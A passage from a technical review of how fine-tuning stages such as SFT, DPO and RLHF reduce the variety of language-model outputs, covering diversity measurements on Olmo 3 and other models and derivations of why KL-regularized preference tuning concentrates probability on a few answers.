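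The published expected deviance for stories without an opening is 0.319, but with the defaults in the table, the formula can't produce a value above about 0.24. The published values seem to leave out the division by n. With four features, leaving it out doubles every value, so comparisons between openings aren't affected.

Labeling is a bigger problem. Without an opening, the nurse was almost never male but scored only 0.726 as female, because the judges often found the gender unclear. In the greedy-decoded story, a woman named Sarah works in intensive care and moves in with a man named Marcus, but the word "nurse" never appears. Gemini did not classify the nurse as female, and GPT-5 did not find a couple. Starting the story with "the nurse and her partner" removes much of this ambiguity. The drop in deviance from 0.319 to 0.035 may therefore mostly reflect easier labeling, especially since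 the effective number is 2.1 in both cases.

Rios-Sialer interprets the rise in same-sex couples after "his partner" as an implicit association between male nurses and same-sex relationships. The survey used for the comparison found the same association, with 41.8% of male nurses and 12.0% of female nurses identifying as lesbian, gay or bisexual, although the respondents were self-selected. In nine stories with the "his partner" opening, the nurse was still a woman, which is clearer evidence of a strong default. The experiment didn't include a base model, so it can't show whether this default comes from the training text or from fine-tuning.

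### Building similarity into entropy

Instead of choosing features, Herbold and Lemmerich adjust the probability of each text to include similar texts. They call the result objective-weighted entropy, because the user chooses an objective function $o(y, y')$ that measures how similar two texts are. For complete outputs, the adjusted probability is

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto \sum_{y'} o(y, y')\,p(y')$$

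If only identical texts count as similar, the result is the ordinary probability. If two texts have a similarity of 1 when they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise, the method groups answers as semantic entropy does. The similarity function can also use values in between, such as cosine similarities between embeddings. Herbold and Lemmerich recommend strict groups for multiple-choice questions and graded similarity for essays and summaries. A separate filter restricts the calculation to texts with a given opening, so that different parts of the tree can be compared. Herbold and Lemmerich present the method as theory and didn't test it on a model.

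The formula doesn't quite reproduce semantic entropy when applied to complete outputs. If we group the outputs of the red/blue tree by color, each of the three has a weight of 1/2, which becomes 1/3 after rescaling. The entropy is then 1.58 bits instead of 1, because "blue" is counted twice. We can correct this by skipping the rescaling and averaging −log₂ of the weights, using the outputs' original probabilities. Every weight is 1/2, so the average is 1 bit.

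### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the question:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Where is the next token hard to predict? | Local entropy |
| Which token changes the final answer? | Forking-path analysis |
| What is typical of texts with a given opening? | Default feature scores |
| How much do those texts differ on chosen features? | Expected deviance |
| How many different meanings do the answers have? | Semantic or objective-weighted entropy |

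Local entropy takes by far the least computation to measure, since one rollout gives a value for every position along it. Feature scores took about 200 stories per opening in the nurse experiment, plus the judges' work, and forking-path analysis requires sampling at many positions in every output. It is practical to select positions using local entropy and then sample continuations only there.

Running forking-path analysis on a base model and its fine-tuned version from the same partial texts would show whether fine-tuning removes forks, moves them or makes one side of a fork much more likely. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that RLVR substantially changes only a small fraction of next-token distributions, so there may be few positions to check for models trained this way.

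## Which training stages and data remove variety

Comparing a base model with its released chat version can't show which stage of training made the answers more alike. Researchers suspected RLHF early on, and Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first controlled tests of its effect in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, one with only SFT on example summaries and the other with SFT followed by RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version then wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

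After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in both wording and meaning, although a score from an NLI classifier hardly changed. Summaries of different posts became only slightly more alike. Kirk and colleagues also strengthened the penalty that keeps the model close to its SFT version. This made summaries of the same post even more alike and lowered their quality, although the researchers had expected it to preserve variety.

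The study didn't include the base model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. It also found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF in models that follow general instructions. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their diversity measures work poorly on long answers. SFT may also have left RLHF little variety to remove, because the example answers in that experiment all came from one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

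Other early work also suggested that SFT reduces variety. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post from the AI company Conjecture, reported more collapse in a GPT-3 model trained with SFT than in one trained with RLHF. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured diversity at each stage of a controlled training process. They distinguished the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of complete outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

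### The branching factor by stage

Developers rarely release the versions of a model between training stages. OLMo 2, a fully open family, is an exception, and so is a set of models from RLHFlow, a public project on RLHF methods. Yang and colleagues used both to measure how BF changes at each stage when the models write stories:

| Model | SFT | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | −42.3% | −20.5% (DPO) |
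| OLMo 2, 13B | −14.9% | −25.6% (DPO) |
| RLHFlow | 4.05 → 2.35 (−42%) | 2.35 → 2.17 (−8%, DPO or PPO) |

PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF traditionally uses. SFT caused the larger drop in two of the three cases and DPO in the third. Training data and methods vary between developers, so Yang and colleagues treat the RLHFlow results as a case study and don't rank the algorithms.

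Over a text of 100 tokens, even the 8% drop divides the effective number of outputs by about 2,900.

A third method, iterative DPO, kept BF higher than ordinary DPO or PPO did. It runs DPO in several rounds, each time collecting new preferences about the model's latest outputs and updating the reference policy. Yang and colleagues suggest that this exposes the model to more of the possible answers. They describe DPO and PPO as offline methods that rely on fixed data. But new outputs alone can't explain the difference, because PPO also generates them throughout training and ended with the same BF as DPO. The updated reference policy and the new preference judgments could still explain it.

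The chat template may also affect the figures for SFT, because Yang and colleagues use it for fine-tuned models but not for base models. The comparison between SFT and preference tuning avoids this problem because the prompt format stays the same.

Guo and colleagues found a different pattern in the first generation of OLMo. SFT hardly affected any of their measures of story diversity, while DPO made sentence structures less varied and vocabulary more varied. However, they compared stories written for different prompts, so SFT could still have made stories for the same prompt much less varied.

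### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues studied the stages in most detail, using Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. The developers of Olmo 3 trained one base model in three ways and released the intermediate versions:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning, from two AI models | 200,000 pairs | RLVR |
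| Instruct | 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from several AI models | 260,000 pairs | RLVR |
| RL-Zero | None | None | Applied directly to the base model |

RL-Zero has six versions, trained with different rewards or for different lengths of time, which brings the total to 13 models, including the base model. Each model answered prompts from 15 tasks, usually 500 prompts per task. The tasks included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They removed the Think models' reasoning before comparing the answers.

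This table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score, which estimates the number of different answers among the 16, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. For stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the fine-tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The sampling settings explain little of the loss. The base model's answers would have been only slightly more varied at the settings its developers recommend.

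Instruct started from the Think model after its SFT stage, so the Think and Instruct lines in the table are not fully separate. Instruct's 38% loss of diversity combines the effects of two rounds of SFT. The first round removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the second restored 24 percentage points. The second round increased diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks, though only slightly on some. SFT trains the model to imitate its examples, so it doesn't always make answers more alike, and varied examples can restore some of the variety that an earlier round removed.

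Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects when variety disappears. They suspect that the Think examples were too uniform because they came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and they advise developers to use more sources. This is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the Instruct data also included function calls and left out the reasoning, and the Instruct model had an extra round of training. The Instruct sources they name are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, all from OpenAI. A direct test would train one copy of the base model on answers from two models and another copy on answers from ten, using the same prompts.

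### Differences between tasks

The paper also concludes that broader SFT data moves the sharpest drop to DPO. That is true of the Instruct line on only six of the 15 tasks. On the other nine, including stories and contested topics, the combined SFT rounds removed more than DPO did. These are the changes on six of the tasks, again as percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
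|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | −37 | −44 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | −8 | −48 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | −39 | +21 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |

In the Instruct line, DPO removed the most diversity where SFT had left the most. On GSM8K, DPO increased diversity, but the reinforcement learning stage then reduced it by 37 percentage points.

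The losses on contested topics may be partly an artifact of the embeddings, which can miss disagreement between answers on the same subject. Karouzos and colleagues also used an NLI score that rises above 1 when answers contradict each other more than they support each other. On PRISM it was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. So the Think model's answers still tended to disagree, even though their embedding distance was almost the same as the Instruct model's. The score can't distinguish a real range of opinions from inconsistency.

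### Why RL-Zero kept its variety

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning hardly reduces variety when a developer skips SFT and DPO, because the RL-Zero models changed so little that they would be expected to keep most of their variety. In most tests they weren't much better than the base model. On GSM8K, the base model answered 56% of questions correctly on the first try, and the RL-Zero versions scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On stories, the AI judge rated the RL-Zero versions about equal to the base model.

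One RL-Zero version did improve at programming. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, was 66.5%, compared with the base model's 1.6%. Its answers as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's, but its correct programs were more alike, with an average embedding distance of 0.071 compared with 0.123. The base model's distance is uncertain because that model wrote so few correct programs, but the result suggests that a high overall diversity score can hide a loss of variety among correct answers.

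How much diversity remained also depended on the type of reward. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while one rewarded for passing programming tests kept 88%.

### Suppressing the reasoning

Think models write out their reasoning before answering, which could make their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each response with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to its answer. They report that diversity didn't recover on any task, and conclude that training had built the loss of diversity into the model's weights.

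Their own figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries:

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Contested topics | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| Math word problems | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |

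Without reasoning, the Think model's summaries of Reddit posts were almost as varied as the base model's. But summary quality fell: the AI judge preferred the model's CNN/DailyMail summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from bad summaries. On the other 12 tasks, diversity rose by at most 0.046 and sometimes fell.

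Suppressing the reasoning also lowered the models' accuracy by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. So a user can't generally get varied answers from a Think model by turning its reasoning off. The test covers only the final answers, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning itself varies.

### Removing errors and losing alternatives

A model that stops making mistakes gives less varied answers, and nobody would miss that variety. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real loss of alternatives on six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured diversity among all 16 answers to a prompt ($D_a$) and among the correct ones only ($D_c$). Dividing the fall in $D_c$ by the fall in $D_a$ gives the share of the loss that remains when only correct answers count:

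$$\text{share} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

Applying this to the published figures for the base and final Instruct models gives:

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Math word problems | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
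| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, almost all of the lost variety came from wrong answers. On the other five tasks, most of the loss remained even among correct answers. The paper's text gives different percentages, such as 38% rather than 62% for MBPP. The 38% seems to be the share due to removing errors, since the two figures add up to 100%. The paper also measures how much correct MBPP programs differ in structure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think, which also shows a loss of variety among correct answers.

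These shares are rough because $D_c$ includes only prompts that the model answered correctly at least twice. For the base model, these are mostly the easier problems, while a fine-tuned model also solves harder ones, so the two averages cover different sets of problems. Also, when a mathematics problem has a single right answer, $D_c$ measures only how much the explanations differ.

Whether this narrowing is harmful depends on the task. A student who wants one correct solution loses nothing if the other 15 explain it the same way. Variety matters more on IFEval, where prompts set rules such as a required format but leave much of the content open, and the fine-tuned models' acceptable answers were less varied. Stories and contested topics have no automatic check, so the same calculation isn't possible for them.

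### Majority votes and repeated attempts

Varied attempts are useful when a program can combine them. On GSM8K, a majority vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but improved the Think model's by only 0.4 percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the small gain to the Think model's nearly identical correct answers, which add no independent evidence. A simpler explanation is that the Think model was already 93% accurate, so voting could hardly improve it.

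They also compared two models with similar accuracy, which removes this problem. On algebra, one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model without reasoning both scored about 49%. Voting raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 percentage points and Think's by 7. RL-Zero's correct answers were also about twice as varied.

But voting counts only final answers, so variety among correct explanations can't directly help it. Its benefit depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the rest. Another solves every problem half the time, and its wrong answers are all different. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but voting would not help the first model and would bring the second close to 100%. Varied explanations may be a sign that a model is more like the second one.

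Voting can also lower accuracy. On TruthfulQA, where questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, it reduced the Think model's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%. When a model's most common answer is wrong, voting selects it more often than a single sample would.

Researchers often measure how much repeated attempts help with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* that as SFT improved pass@1 on reasoning tasks, pass@k rapidly got worse, and later reinforcement learning didn't restore it. They attribute this to the model concentrating on a single line of reasoning and a single answer for each question.

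The Olmo 3 results are more favorable to fine-tuning. On algebra, pass@16 was 76% for the base model, 79% for Think and 81% for Instruct. Fine-tuning improved single attempts so much that 16 less varied attempts still solved more problems. The advantage might disappear with hundreds of attempts, which the study didn't test. Concentration did have a visible downside when Karouzos and colleagues compared the two fine-tuned models on HumanEval. Think solved 87.7% of problems in one attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%.

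### Chat templates and JSON

The format of a prompt can also reduce variety without any change to the model. A chat template surrounds the user's message with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) report in *The Price of Format* that these templates reduce diversity. Testing a fine-tuned model with and without its template would separate this effect from the effect of training.

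The requested answer format also affects variety. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave 44 models 31 prompts such as "Name a tree", four times each at temperature 1. The models had to reply either with a single word or in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, which is −log₂ of its estimated share of the other models' answers, so rarer answers score higher.

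Asking for JSON lowered the average surprisal from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, which means that the models' answers became more alike. For the prompt "Pick a word", the share of replies that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%. Other formats had different effects:

| Requested format | Change in average surprisal |
|---|---|
| JSON | −0.22 bits |
| XML | −0.19 bits |
| YAML | Not significant |
| CSV | Not significant |
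| Square brackets | +0.13 bits |

Parikh suggests that training models to use software tools is the main cause, because tools usually expect JSON or XML. The study can't confirm this, since it didn't compare models before and after such training. Pretraining text may also contribute, because every data format, including YAML and CSV, made "serendipity" more common.

Despite the paper's title, each model's answers became only slightly less varied. The number of different answers divided by the number of samples fell from 0.42 to 0.39, or from about 1.7 different words in four replies to about 1.6. Requesting JSON mostly changed which word a model gave most often. When asked for a color, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. More commonly, a model switched from an unusual word to the most popular one, so different models gave the same answer more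 often.

Some models did lose variety of both kinds. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 2.63 to 1.32 bits, and its ratio of different answers fell from 0.56 to 0.42. Enforcing valid JSON through the software that runs the models, instead of only asking for it, lowered the average surprisal by only another 0.03 bits, so the request accounts for nearly all of the effect.

### How much preference tuning removes

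The changes at DPO look larger when compared with the diversity left after SFT. In the Think line, DPO removed 4% of the base model's diversity, but only 38% was left by then, so it removed about a tenth of what it could have removed. In the Instruct line it removed 23 of the remaining 62 percentage points, or 37%. Even on this scale, the effect varies widely between tasks:

| Task | Think, change at DPO | Instruct, change at DPO |
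|---|---|---|
| Stories | −15% | −18% |
| Contested topics | −11% | −32% |
| Reddit summaries | −5% | −25% |
| News summaries (XSum) | −29% | −71% |
| Math word problems | −15% | +34% |

For stories, the two lines lost nearly the same share of their diversity at DPO, although their training examples differed. BF for story writing fell by a similar amount at the preference stage, between 8% and 26%. SFT removed more in most of these cases, including 56% of semantic diversity in the Think line.

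The large losses of diversity on summaries fit the early result of Kirk and colleagues, but part of the loss may reflect better quality. In the Instruct line, the AI judge preferred the model's XSum summaries to the reference summaries 52% of the time before DPO and 94% after it, so many of the summaries that disappeared were probably poor. The Reddit summaries are better evidence that preference tuning also removes good alternatives. On that task, the judge's preference hardly changed, from 72% to 70%, while diversity fell by a quarter.

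## Why preference tuning concentrates probability

Preference tuning usually removes some of the variety left after SFT, and the objective explains part of this loss. RLHF maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and we can calculate exactly which distribution over answers maximizes this objective. At the penalty strengths developers typically choose, that distribution can put nearly all its probability on a few answers. Separately, training can lose variety by failing to reach that distribution.

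### The optimum of reward and penalty

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective from the first section is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

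Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which gives the same derivation, describes the result as the original policy tilted exponentially by the reward. Each increase of β in an answer's reward multiplies its weight by e, or about 2.7. Only the ratio r/β matters, so a given β is large or small only relative to the scale of the rewards. DPO has the same optimum.

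### Small gaps and ties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two answers at the optimum, which makes Z cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, the odds in favor of the better answer grow exponentially with the difference in reward. A reward gap of 0.1 gives the better answer odds of 2.7 to 1 when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.01. When β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, the odds are about 10⁴³ to 1.

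If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference policy. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 9% of the time and by another 1% of the time, and every correct solution earns the same reward. As β falls, the share of wrong answers approaches zero and the two methods approach 90% and 10%, but the ratio between them stays 9 to 1 at every value of β.

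GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. But the correct answers are exactly as varied as the base model's. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) similarly argues that when entropy falls because accuracy rises, correct responses need not become less diverse. So the equal-reward result explains why rare solutions stay rare, but not why a fine-tuned model's correct answers become more alike, as they did in most of the Olmo 3 tests.

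When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, which one is more likely at the optimum depends on β. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and an answer about seven times rarer has a reward of 1. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β is about 0.13. The common answer is more likely if the penalty is stronger than that, and the higher-reward answer is more likely if it is weaker.

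### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Reward models in RLHF usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a rater prefers one answer are the exponential of the reward gap. If a share p of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Putting this into the ratio above gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

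Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result and report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The odds among raters then go up to the 10th or even the 100th power. If the two answers start out equally likely, the preferred one ends up with these shares:

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
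|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% (reward gap of 0.1) | 52.5% | 55% | 73% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

At a β of 0.01, every entry would be above 99.99%. The effect extends beyond political opinions. If raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, or one of two ways to open a story, preference tuning can nearly eliminate the other from the model's outputs.

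Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. This is a confusing way to put it, because the penalty resists concentration, and a larger β would mean less amplification. The difficulty is that one constant controls two things. We can split the penalty into

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first term rewards variety and the second rewards answers that are likely under the reference policy. A developer who lowers β to let the model improve on the reference policy also lowers the reward for variety.

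Some amplification may be useful. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Concentrating probability on the majority's choice then cancels individual mistakes, as a vote would, but it does harm when the disagreement reflects different values or tastes.

Trained models are also less extreme than the table suggests. DPO removed 37% of the diversity remaining in the Instruct line of Olmo 3, which is a large loss but leaves the outputs far from unanimous. Training runs are finite, and reward models may not learn the exact preference gap between every two answers.

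### When raters prefer familiar text

Even raters who agree about quality could reduce variety if they also liked familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and link it to findings from psychology, such as people's tendency to like things they have seen before. They model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

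where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones among equally useful answers. With γ = 2, for example, three equally good jokes with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would end up with probabilities of 66%, 24% and 11%. Unlike the equal-reward result, this mechanism reduces variety among equally good answers relative to the base model.

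To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters found the more typical of two answers more helpful. They used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and both answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness. They estimated α at 0.57 when they used one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 when they used another. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.4 to 1.5.

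We can't put these estimates directly into the formula for γ because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, doing so would give γ = 6.7. For answers of 200 tokens, the whole-answer coefficient is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, which gives a γ of only 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.29 at β = 0.01.

If two 200-token stories are equally useful but one has a log-probability 0.1 nats per token higher, that story's reward is 0.057 higher. This multiplies its odds against the other story by 1.8 when β is 0.1, and by about 300 when β is 0.01. Typicality bias could therefore have a modest or a strong effect, depending on β, but the measured α doesn't establish the very strong sharpening that a γ of 6.7 would imply.

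There are other reasons for caution. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more helpful and easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues also examined four preference datasets without matching answers for correctness, and the preferred answer was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs. One of those datasets contains GPT-4's judgments, so it isn't evidence about people. The formula also uses the same model to define typicality and to serve as the reference policy, whereas RLHF usually starts from an SFT model.

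If the bias is real, collecting more preference data of the same kind won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it.

A test on stories gives little support to the hypothesis that DPO sharpens the distribution towards typical text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training and scored their stories by the average −log p per token under the other family's base model. SFT lowered this score by 9% for OLMo-2 and 25% for Zephyr, making the stories more predictable. DPO then raised it slightly, leaving total reductions of 7% and 24%, although under the hypothesis it should have fallen further. DPO did make the stories more predictable to each family's own final model, so it may have taught each family its own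 style rather than a preference for generally typical text. The study used only ten story prompts.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also used the models as judges, because developers often collect preferences from AI models. If training made those judges favor predictable writing, each generation of models could make the next one's outputs less diverse. When the judges were asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point. For the pairs that differed most in predictability, the data are still compatible with an increase of up to about five points.

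### Possible answers that almost never appear

The exponential in the optimal policy is never zero, so every answer the reference policy can produce remains possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that no answer's probability reaches zero. In the table above, the 80/20 preference leaves the minority answer with a probability of about one in a million. A sample of ten answers would almost certainly miss it, and the effective number of answers would be barely above 1.

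Some researchers reverse the two distributions in the penalty, using $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ instead of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This forward KL penalty grows sharply when the model neglects something the reference policy often produces. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two equally likely answers with a reward gap of 0.1, the formulas leave the weaker answer with these shares:

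| β | Usual (reverse) KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴² % | 0.5% |

Forward KL also allows concentration. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best strategy's share can get arbitrarily close to 100% if its lead in reward is large enough relative to β. But as β shrinks, the weaker answer's share falls roughly in proportion to β, rather than exponentially as it does under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasize that the type of KL matters less than β, the rewards and the reference policy. In this example, the type of KL makes little difference when β is 0.1 but a very large difference when β is 0.01.

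### Early leads that grow during training

Training can also reduce variety when the objective doesn't require it. If β is 0, as in some RLVR recipes, and every correct answer earns the same reward, then any distribution over correct answers is optimal. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes that a model may then settle on one answer, but the reward doesn't require it to. Whether it does depends on the course of training.

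Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this course in a simplified model that chooses directly among a few outcomes. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome i, and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. When training follows the exact gradient of expected reward,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

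Each outcome's update is proportional to its current probability. If two correct answers have the same advantage, the more common one gets the larger update. This makes it more common still, so its next update is even larger.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. If we follow the equation until errors fall to 1%, the correct answers end up at about 88% and 11%. Their ratio grows from 2 to about 8, even though they receive the same reward. At the optimum with a KL penalty, the ratio would still be 2.

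When rewards are equal, the ratio between the answers grows more and more slowly, because both advantages shrink towards zero as errors disappear. Sinha and colleagues' claim that the growth is exponential is therefore too strong in this case. They also call collapse inevitable, but a KL penalty pulls the answers back towards their original ratio, though a weak penalty may do so too slowly to matter.

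In one experiment, a small program moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. When trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, the program put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for entropy. Dividing each outcome's reward by its frequency removed the advantage of common outcomes. The program then visited all four regions, and its distance from the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003.

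A language model behaved similarly in an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, who rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for producing either 1 or 2 in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model was more likely to produce, though apparently not all. The equal-reward formula can't explain a run that settles on 2, because the optimum never reverses which number is more likely, so training must have amplified an accidental lead for 2.

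Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made summaries more alike. This also conflicts with the formula if the SFT model was more varied than the tuned model, because a larger β should have brought the optimum closer to the SFT model.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, give another reason why training could miss part of the optimum. Maximizing reward with the usual penalty is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the model to π*. This divergence penalizes a model heavily for giving answers that π* excludes, but fairly lightly for missing some of the answers π* includes. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this account applies mainly to models too simple to match π*, and that a flexible model can match all of it by minimizing either forward or reverse KL. Their argument applies when optimization succeeds completely, so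 a flexible model could still miss part of π* in a finite training run.

### Changing the rewards

Remedies help test these explanations, because each changes a different part of the process. GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards with a method called MARA. It picks the good answer z that is most likely under the reference policy, then replaces the reward of every answer y above a quality threshold with

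$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

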